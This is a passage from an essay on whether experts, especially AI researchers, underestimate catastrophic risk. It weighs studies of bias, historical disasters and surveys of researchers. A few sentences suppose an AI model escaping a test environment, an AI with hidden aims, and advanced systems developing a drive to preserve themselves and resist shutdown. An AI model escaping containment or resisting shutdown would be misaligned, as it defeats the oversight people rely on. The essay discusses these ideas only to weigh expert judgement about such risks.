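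But before the adjustments the gap was small. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, of which there were only nine. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that the result depends on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau's classification of academic disciplines effectively excluded four teams whose 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl brought them back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in the original and two very similar versions.

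Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was an error and say their conclusions need no correction. Whoever is right, a finding about 71 teams that disappears when four of them are put back into the analysis is too fragile to support a claim about scientists in general. It is also unclear which answer a supporter of immigration would want because, as a reader of the blog post pointed out, some libertarians favour immigration partly in the hope that it will weaken support for the welfare state.

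Borjas and Breznau also describe two experiments by other researchers that randomised a study's conclusion. In one, psychologists reviewed manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts differed only in whether these activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists preferred the version in which the activists were doing better. In the other, Norwegian researchers thought a study's design was better when its conclusion suited left-liberal views. These experiments are stronger evidence that experts judge methods by results, though prior beliefs could again be the reason.

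### Near misses

A near miss is an event that would have been a disaster without good luck. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments on how people, including NASA staff, learn from near misses. Participants judged a manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks to save time. In one version the mission went smoothly, in another a fault appeared but the mission survived by luck, and in a third the same fault ruined it. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and lower after the failure.

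Participants wrongly treated the near miss like a success, when a near miss and a disaster are equally good evidence about whether a part is faulty. Suppose that a part is equally likely to be sound, in which case it fails on 1 flight in 100, or faulty, in which case it fails on half of all flights. After a flight on which the part works, the probability that it is faulty falls from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent. After a flight on which it fails, the probability rises to about 98 per cent, whether or not luck then saves the spacecraft.

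In a further experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not. This is some of the best evidence that professionals show a form of normalcy bias when judging a technological hazard in their own field.

An AI company could make the same mistake. If a model broke out of a test environment and did no damage, the company might conclude that its safeguards had worked, when only luck had prevented harm. The people who worry most about AI can make the opposite mistake and treat a chatbot's odd answer as a near miss. It is a near miss only if it could have led to something much worse, and AI systems seldom have a broken part that would show this. The experiments also asked people to react to brief descriptions, and engineers who investigate a real fault for months may learn more from it.

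### Judges

The best evidence that training protects people from bias comes from a 2016 study of legal reasoning by Dan Kahan and several colleagues. Kahan's earlier skin cream experiment had suggested that skill makes bias worse. In the 2016 study, the researchers gave the same legal problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem was whether people who left water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. The water was for migrants crossing the border illegally in one version and for workers building a border fence in the other.

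When Kahan's team asked people to interpret statutes, members of the public tended to answer in line with their cultural and political values, and law students did only modestly better. The judges' and lawyers' answers didn't depend on their values. But when the team asked the judges about the dangers of climate change and legal marijuana, the judges split along the same lines as the public. They had learned to read statutes impartially, but that skill didn't extend to judging these risks.

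The toxicologists were not protected in this way, even though the question of whether animal tests predict human cancer is central to their field. One likely reason is that lawyers largely agree on how to read a statute, while toxicologists were deeply divided over whether their main method works. Neil and colleagues call the affiliation bias a natural result of this ambiguity. Slovic similarly argues in the review *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that scientists' values affect their views of risk most when working at the limits of their expertise.

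### Is AI catastrophe an AI researcher's subject?

To estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, a researcher has to judge how capable AI systems will become, whether training could give them aims that nobody intended, whether such a system could kill people on a large scale, and whether companies or governments would stop it in time. Her professional training helps her with the first two. The others depend on biology, military affairs and politics, where she is largely outside her field, like a judge asked about the climate.

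Even on technical questions, an AI researcher is more like a toxicologist than a judge. She knows how present systems behave, but researchers have no agreed method for predicting the behaviour of much more capable ones, just as toxicologists had no agreed method for predicting effects in people from effects in rats. Kahan's results for law students suggest that some training in a subject isn't enough to protect against bias, and that protection comes from long practice at a task that other professionals can check. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting a global catastrophe.

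This applies to AI safety researchers too. They have usually read more of the arguments about catastrophe than other AI researchers, which is a good reason to listen to them. But reading arguments is not the kind of experience that protected the judges, and safety researchers have no more experience of superintelligent systems than anyone else.

If expertise protects AI researchers from bias within their own subject, researchers at companies and universities should agree more closely on narrow technical questions than on the chance of extinction. For example, they might agree about whether a particular test can detect a hidden aim in an AI system but disagree widely about whether governments would act on the result. If their answers to the technical questions also differed by employer, their expertise would be protecting them very little.

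### Who enters the field

An affiliation effect can appear even if no employer has changed anyone's mind. People who think a technology is safe are more likely to choose a career building it, and people who think it is dangerous are more likely to avoid it or work on making it safer.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 graduates, half put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and half at 20 per cent, and they choose their jobs accordingly.

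| | Join an AI company to build models | Join a safety research group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduates who say 1% | 100 | 10 |
| Graduates who say 20% | 25 | 75 |
| Average estimate among those who join | 4.8% | 17.8% |

A survey would find that safety researchers gave estimates nearly four times as high as company staff did. Everybody still believes what they believed as students, so critics would be wrong to attribute the difference to company staff's salaries and shares or to safety researchers' funding depending on fear.

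Selection could explain much of what the surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists found. A chemist who thinks most synthetic chemicals are poisonous is unlikely to apply to a chemical company, and the company is unlikely to hire her. Borjas and Breznau suspect that policy research may similarly attract people who care a great deal about the policies they study.

Who chooses to work at AI companies can hide a bias as well as create the appearance of one. Some people join because they are frightened of AI and hope to make it safer. If enough of them do, the average estimate of risk inside a company could match the average outside it, even if the company's shares and culture lowered every employee's estimate. A survey that compares AI researchers by employer at a single moment therefore can't do much to confirm or rule out the effect of a personal stake.

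Following new recruits over time would help, as it would in testing Bénabou's model of shared denial. It would help more if a company randomly assigned new researchers to either a team that builds models or a team that tests them for dangerous behaviour. If the two groups' estimates then diverged, selection could not be the reason. But the groups might still have learned different things, since one would have watched models succeed at useful work while the other tried to make them misbehave.

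## Historical cases of experts and dangerous technology

Historians can compare what experts said about a past danger with what happened next, which nobody can do yet for an AI catastrophe. People who think AI experts are in denial often cite such cases, especially the physicists who doubted that anyone could release atomic energy. But an expert can be wrong without being biased, and telling the difference requires knowing what evidence the expert had at the time. Several famous cases look different when that evidence is considered.

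### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from splitting atoms were "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of a way to do it. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings the number of atoms splitting would be

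2^80 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24

which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In December 1942 physicists in Chicago produced a chain reaction of this kind.

Rutherford is a less clear example of normalcy bias than he first seems. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the newspaper report was about breaking up nuclei with accelerated protons and mentioned neutrons only briefly. Most protons miss the nucleus, so this method uses far more energy than it releases. Rutherford was right about that, and no power station uses the method today. He also had exaggerated claims to correct. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes a newspaper that had announced, on his authority, that splitting the atom might multiply the world's electrical power by 160.

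Accounts differ on how completely Rutherford dismissed hopes for atomic energy. In one version he was talking only about the methods and knowledge of the day. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a press cable in the Otago Daily Times, has him saying that experiments had already proved the hopes to be moonshine. A 1939 biography that Szilard's editors cite quotes him as believing that physicists were not likely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. If he said "ever", he went beyond his evidence, because James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory only the year before and nobody knew yet what it could do.

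Szilard had no evidence for a chain reaction either. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed unstable only because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He patented the chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he couldn't find an element that worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same week, chemists in Berlin were finishing their paper on splitting uranium with neutrons. Rutherford's low opinion of the idea five years earlier hardly needs a psychological explanation, given that even its most committed believer had given up on it by then.

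### Two ideas of caution

When Szilard heard about the Berlin discovery in January 1939, he saw that uranium might give off neutrons as it split, which could lead to a bomb. He wanted physicists to keep any such result from the Germans. He asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to suggest this to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, and Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When the two asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

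Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi was following the rule that scientists shouldn't claim an effect until someone has shown it, which is a good rule for publishing science but a bad one for deciding whether to take precautions. If Fermi made a mistake, it was in how he responded to his own estimate of a 10 per cent chance. Bengio retells the story in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* to make a point about AI.

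Fermi set up his own experiment within weeks instead of avoiding the question, and in March 1939 it confirmed Szilard's result. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Fermi still wanted to publish, but he went along with the majority, who didn't, until a French team published first.

The discovery that a chain reaction was possible is some evidence that Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent was too low, since a physicist who had said 50 per cent would have given that outcome five times the probability. But Fermi also erred in the other direction. In the following months, he and Szilard came to think that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake.

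### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion yielded 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that the laboratory's scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as 5 to 6.

The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a lot of energy. The designers expected most of the energy to come this way and thought that lithium-7, which made up about 60 per cent of the lithium, would add little. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a free neutron. The extra tritium fed the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium. Denial is a poor explanation for this mistake, because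 the designers wanted a powerful bomb and underestimating it put their own colleagues in danger.

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had also allowed for a bigger explosion than they expected. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives 6 megatons as the maximum prediction, but *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) cites a message that the designers sent eleven days before the test, giving 15 megatons as an upper limit that they did not expect but that safety plans should cover. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told his staff to keep aircraft far enough away for an even bigger explosion. Kunkle worked for the laboratory that designed the bomb and Ristvet for a defence agency, so neither was a neutral historian, but here they rely on a document from the time. The actual yield was about 15 megatons, more than twice the designers' best guess and close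 to their upper limit.

The greater harm came from radioactive fallout, which reached inhabited islands and overexposed about 665 residents. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield, since a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of similar height and size. The planners had misjudged the fallout, and the evidence for something like normalcy bias is better here. In 1952 they had set off another large hydrogen bomb on a coral reef. Wellerstein says it produced much the same contamination, but the wind carried it out to sea, and monitoring seems to have been done only on islands. Many planners concluded there had been very little fallout. They had treated a near miss as a success, as NASA staff did in the experiments by Dillon and Tinsley.

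Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the public that the wind had shifted unexpectedly, but the test's scientists reported that the winds were within the normal error of the forecast. Wellerstein thinks Strauss wanted to reassure people rather than tell the truth. His statement therefore does not show what the experts believed.

### Challenger

Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, people who worked on the shuttle disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about how dangerous it was. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched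 a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The space shuttle is a rare case in which we can say who was underestimating the risk. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets had failed. Feynman thought special care might bring a mature rocket's failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. If the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, the chance of at least two losses was about 39 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million.

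The reason the managers' figure was so low is less clear. Feynman suggested that they may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or may have sincerely believed the figure because they were so out of touch with their engineers. Only the second would be an error of judgement. The estimates for the main engines look like an affiliation effect, since engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. But money can't be the full explanation, because the people who checked the shuttle's flight software belonged to the same programme and depended on the same funding, and Feynman found their standards excellent. They treated any error found in a final test as very serious and tried to trace its origin.

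The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She first suspected that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but came to believe that they had followed the rules. She called what went wrong the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept something they would once have treated as a fault.

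The fault was in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but after a flight in 1981 engineers found that it had. They calculated that a ring could lose more rubber than this and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. They treated similar damage later as already accounted for, and when they found worse damage, they did another analysis and accepted that too. At one point the gas had eaten a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge with a beam that has cracked a third of the way through. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

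The engineers Vaughan studied noticed the fault and wrote reports about it, but over several years their idea of normal changed. The 24 flights without a disaster helped to persuade them, although so short a record is weak evidence of safety. This process differs from normalcy bias, in which people assume from the start that all is well. To look for it in an AI company, an investigator could check whether staff set limits on a model's misbehaviour in advance and then moved those limits after a model crossed them.

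The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, testified that the managers had made the engineers prove the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove a launch was safe. McLuckie had described normalcy bias in nearly the same terms, as putting the burden of proof on whoever gives the warning.

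The engineers also had more evidence than they realised. They looked only at the seven flights with O-ring damage, and since some of those had been warm, temperature didn't seem to matter much. The commission later added the 17 flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The people who wanted to stop the launch missed this pattern too, so wishful thinking is not a good explanation for the oversight.

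### The wave in the 2008 calculation

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated the height of a possible tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant three years before one wrecked the plant in March 2011. In 2002 a Japanese government panel had warned that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and 6 per cent for any particular stretch. In 2008 TEPCO modelled such an earthquake off Fukushima and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The ground around the worst-hit reactors was 10 metres above sea level, and the plant's defences were designed for a wave of less than 6 metres.

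Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and TEPCO built no new sea wall while it waited. He may have sincerely doubted the panel's forecast, which was disputed. But the forecast of a 6 per cent chance over 30 years works out at about 1 in 500 a year. Even if he gave the panel only a one in ten chance of being right, the risk was still about 1 in 5,000 a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's target for existing plants is no more than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years. A flood on the site would not have made such damage certain, but TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that one could cut off all power. On these figures, even a very sceptical executive had good reason to act, so doubt about the forecast doesn't fully explain the delay.

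An independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that TEPCO had worried that new safety requirements would interrupt the running of its reactors or weaken its position in lawsuits. That is evidence of self-interest, though TEPCO could have had this worry whether or not its managers underestimated the tsunami. The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed features of Japanese culture such as obedience and group loyalty. But another Japanese company had built the Onagawa plant more than 14 metres above the sea after one of its engineers insisted, and that plant shut down safely even though it was closer to the earthquake.

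Courts have disagreed about how seriously TEPCO's executives should have taken the company's 2008 tsunami estimate. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two others of criminal negligence. In 2022 another court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, but an appeal court overturned that order in 2025. The estimate is hard to judge partly because it looks more accurate in hindsight than it was. The earthquake that struck released more than ten times as much energy as the one TEPCO had modelled, so the close match between the predicted and actual waves was partly luck.

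### Specialists who raised the alarm

In 1942, while physicists in Berkeley were planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether its heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the atmosphere alight. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it could not. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if it releases energy faster than the hot air loses energy as radiation. In 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a fuller study, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses very readily, and found that the air would still lose energy faster than fusion released it. They nevertheless recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were thin.

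These physicists had strong motives to ignore the question, because they believed they were racing Germany and the project was consuming their lives. Yet they took seriously a danger that nobody had ever observed and that would have killed everyone. They did so in secret, however, and finished the full study only after three atomic bombs had exploded. Accounts differ on how large they thought the risk was. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told her that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Bethe rejected this account and said that ignition was impossible.

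The ignition calculation was right, but similar calculations can go wrong. For the Castle Bravo test, scientists at the same laboratory misjudged a single nuclear reaction and underestimated the yield by a factor of more than two. An extinction risk can therefore be higher than careful, unbiased experts think.

In the 1970s, biologists warned that their own work could be dangerous. Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague phoned to object. In 1974 he and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain kinds of gene-splicing, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They let most experiments go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated danger. For some of the riskier ones, they required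 bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

Molecular biologists warned about a technology they depended on. If such dependence tends to make people deny danger, they should have been among the last to speak up. A cynical explanation is that they hoped to head off stricter laws, and the organisers did leave biological weapons off the agenda. The pause was also a small sacrifice, since it lasted only months and covered only some experiments. But their behaviour fits Brunnermeier and Parker's model, which predicts that people see a danger more clearly when they can do something about it. A few hundred scientists controlled nearly all of this research and could stop it by agreement. An individual AI researcher has much less control over what other laboratories do.

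Gene-splicing caused no epidemic, and the American authorities began to relax the rules before the end of the 1970s. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. The specialists probably overestimated the danger, though nobody can be sure how much the precautions helped.

### The famine that did not come

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. He added that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, if ever. The famines of that decade were terrible, but they killed far fewer people than he had predicted. India's wheat harvest was already rising as farmers planted new varieties, from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

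Ehrlich's reasoning resembled some arguments about AI. He saw a quantity growing exponentially and could not see what would stop it from causing a disaster. His critics could have accused him of abnormalcy bias, since he underestimated how well farmers and plant breeders would cope. But he may just have been out of his field, because his forecast depended on agriculture and he was an expert on butterflies and population biology. Experts can become attached to alarming forecasts as well as reassuring ones. In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, wrote that perhaps its most serious flaw was that it had been too optimistic about the future.

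### The side of least drama

Professional norms may also lead experts to publish estimates that are too low. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a less alarming one.

Critics had long accused climate scientists of exaggerating, and Brysse and colleagues tested this charge using reviews that compared earlier projections with what had happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Satellites measured a rise of 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The panel's 2007 report projected a total rise of 18 to 59 centimetres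 by 2100, but this left out any further acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the scientists did not trust their models of it. In trying not to claim too much, they in effect assumed that the ice would keep behaving as it already was.

Scientists had also seen others criticized for a warning that did not come true. In February 1992 NASA announced that a severe ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, after its aircraft found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. A newspaper editorial accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A hole of that kind did open over the Arctic in 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses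 for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in the IPCC's reports.

If Shanklin is right, those scientists believed in the danger and understated it, so they didn't have normalcy bias. They weren't protecting their salaries either, though protecting one's reputation is also a kind of self-interest. But Brysse and colleagues also include cases that are hard to distinguish from normalcy bias. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, and one opponent, Anthony Hallam, wrote that it was more satisfying to look for causes among familiar phenomena. Asking scientists in confidence would help to separate the two groups, because only those avoiding drama in public should give a higher estimate of the risk in private.

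The evidence for least drama is also mixed. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's first report projected too much warming and too large a rise in sea level. Because the reviews they use overlap, some misses count more than once. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a later check, which found that the panel's 1996 report had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, compared with an actual rise of 9. The report underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so other parts of the projection must have been slightly too high. The total error was small for a 30-year forecast, but the part that scientists understood least was again too low.

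### The missing cases

The Thiokol engineers missed the effect of cold because they left out the flights on which nothing had gone wrong. People who judge experts by a list of famous disasters make the same mistake, because they leave out the cases in which nothing went wrong.

Suppose experts hear 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are correct. They dismiss half of the correct warnings and 95 per cent of the false ones, and they prevent the disaster whenever they act on a correct warning.

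| | Experts dismiss the warning | Experts act on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The danger is real | 10 | 10 |
| The danger is not real | 931 | 49 |

If experts dismiss 941 warnings and disaster follows in ten cases, a historian who studies only those ten will find that experts dismissed a warning every time, even though they were right in the other 931 cases. The experts may still have been too dismissive. Acting on every warning would have been better if a disaster does more than about 94 times as much harm as the precautions against it cost. But the historian can't work out whether the experts were too dismissive from the ten disasters alone.

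Knowing the outcome also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers about a city that had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged the decision in advance, 24 per cent thought the precaution was worth the cost, while 57 per cent of those who learned that a flood had then happened thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Anyone who reads TEPCO's 15.7-metre calculation or Boisjoly's warnings about the O-rings today also knows the outcome, although in both cases the people in charge had seen the warning and had time to act on it.

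In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, in which governments were said to have regulated a danger that turned out not to exist, and judged only four to be genuine. This suggests that governments seldom overreact to warnings. It is much weaker evidence of how often warnings are wrong, because the list would not have included false warnings that no government acted on.

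A fairer test of experts would take all the warnings made in a particular year, before anyone knew which were correct, and check which came true. But this would not work for extinction risks. If Bethe had been wrong that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to record the mistake.

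## Surveys of AI researchers

In surveys, at least half of the AI researchers who answer put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or more. People who accuse researchers of normalcy bias or denial usually assume that most of them put the chance close to zero, and that assumption looks wrong. Surveys can't show whether the researchers' estimates are right.

### From 5 per cent to 10

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. The first had 352 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the respondents' median estimate of the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent.

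*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the third round, held in October 2023. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the 1,321 people who answered it. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. A Hungarian article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures.

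| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents to the whole survey | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median estimate | 5% | 10% |
| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who said 10% or more | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, three wordings combined |

The median doubled, but researchers did not become twice as worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump when very few of them change their answers. If 51 researchers in 100 say 5 per cent and 49 say 10 per cent, the median is 5 per cent. If two of the 51 switch to 10 per cent, the median becomes 10 per cent. The mean is less sensitive to such changes, and it rose by only about 2 percentage points.

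The spread of answers is more informative than either average. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reports that in a December 2024 survey, which appears to be the same one, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Anyone who thinks the true risk is about 10 per cent could say that the lowest quarter underestimate it, but would also have to say that the highest quarter exaggerate it.

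In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

### Questions that change the answers

The same surveys show how much answers can depend on wording. In 2023 researchers thought there was an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. In the fourth survey the two dates were still 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues also asked some people to name the year when AI would have a given chance of doing every task, and others to give the chance that it would do so by a given year. The first group's answers implied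 a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34.

Answers to the extinction question were more consistent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the 2023 survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways, with a median answer of 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. But every version mentioned a catastrophe, and people often give too much weight to a rare event they have just read about. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing on similar grounds. The question also covers outcomes other than extinction, so a researcher who expects machines to run the world while people live comfortably could answer 30 per cent and still think extinction very unlikely.

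For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, most of whom worked in universities, in the summer of 2024. They asked what one thing worried the researchers most, without suggesting an answer. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named the problem of aligning or controlling AI.

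This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone can put a 10 per cent chance on catastrophe and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 46 per cent of researchers said that powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 83 per cent said the same of AI spreading false information. Still, if researchers were in denial, they would probably behave roughly this way, rating a danger highly when asked but seldom raising it themselves. The same pattern would also appear if the question let them name only one worry.

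O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability conceals how uncertain they are. A survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet supports this. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, while others thought it low. A third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it, and a survey that required a number would force them to make one up or drop out.

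### The nine in ten who did not reply

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers for its fourth survey, and about 10 per cent replied. If people who see a serious risk are more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI, the results will overstate the profession's concern. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) made this objection to the previous round, which had a response rate of 15 per cent.

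Differences in response rates could cause a large error. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their share of the profession would be about 34 per cent, not the 51 per cent found among respondents. If they were half as likely to reply, perhaps because they were tired of the subject, it would be about 68 per cent. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups had replied at similar rates, which is reassuring, but worried and unworried people within the same group could still have replied at different rates.

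A public event about AI risk at Harvard offers an extreme case of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's average estimate before the talk was 50.5 per cent on a nearly identical question. People who choose to attend a talk on AI catastrophe are not typical of AI researchers, and those who choose to complete a half-hour survey about it may not be either.

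The AI Impacts sample also leaves out many of the people whose judgement matters most. It consists of researchers who publish, and the companies building the most advanced systems have been publishing less. According to the survey paper, staff at those companies are probably underrepresented.

The results are also old for such a fast-moving field. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The poll is too small to establish a trend, but it suggests a similar mix of hope and alarm.

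### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out what lies behind experts' estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some of his professional contacts. He also invited safety researchers from the fellowship that funded his work. In all, 111 people took part, and about two-thirds of those who gave an occupation were academics.

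Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two patterns in their answers. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated, a view Field calls "AI as a controllable tool". Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, a view Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

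He describes them as two distinct world views, but his evidence is a set of correlations between statements, which would also appear if most people stood somewhere in the middle. There was also a good deal of agreement. Although 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77 per cent said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

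The division fits the explanation that experts disagree about cause and effect. Someone who believes an AI system will never want anything has little reason to fear that it will resist being switched off. Respondents who disliked the readings Field gave them also offered reasons. One objected that the reading relied on the assumption that a trend would continue, which is a fair complaint about some arguments for AI risk.

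### Ignorance or avoidance

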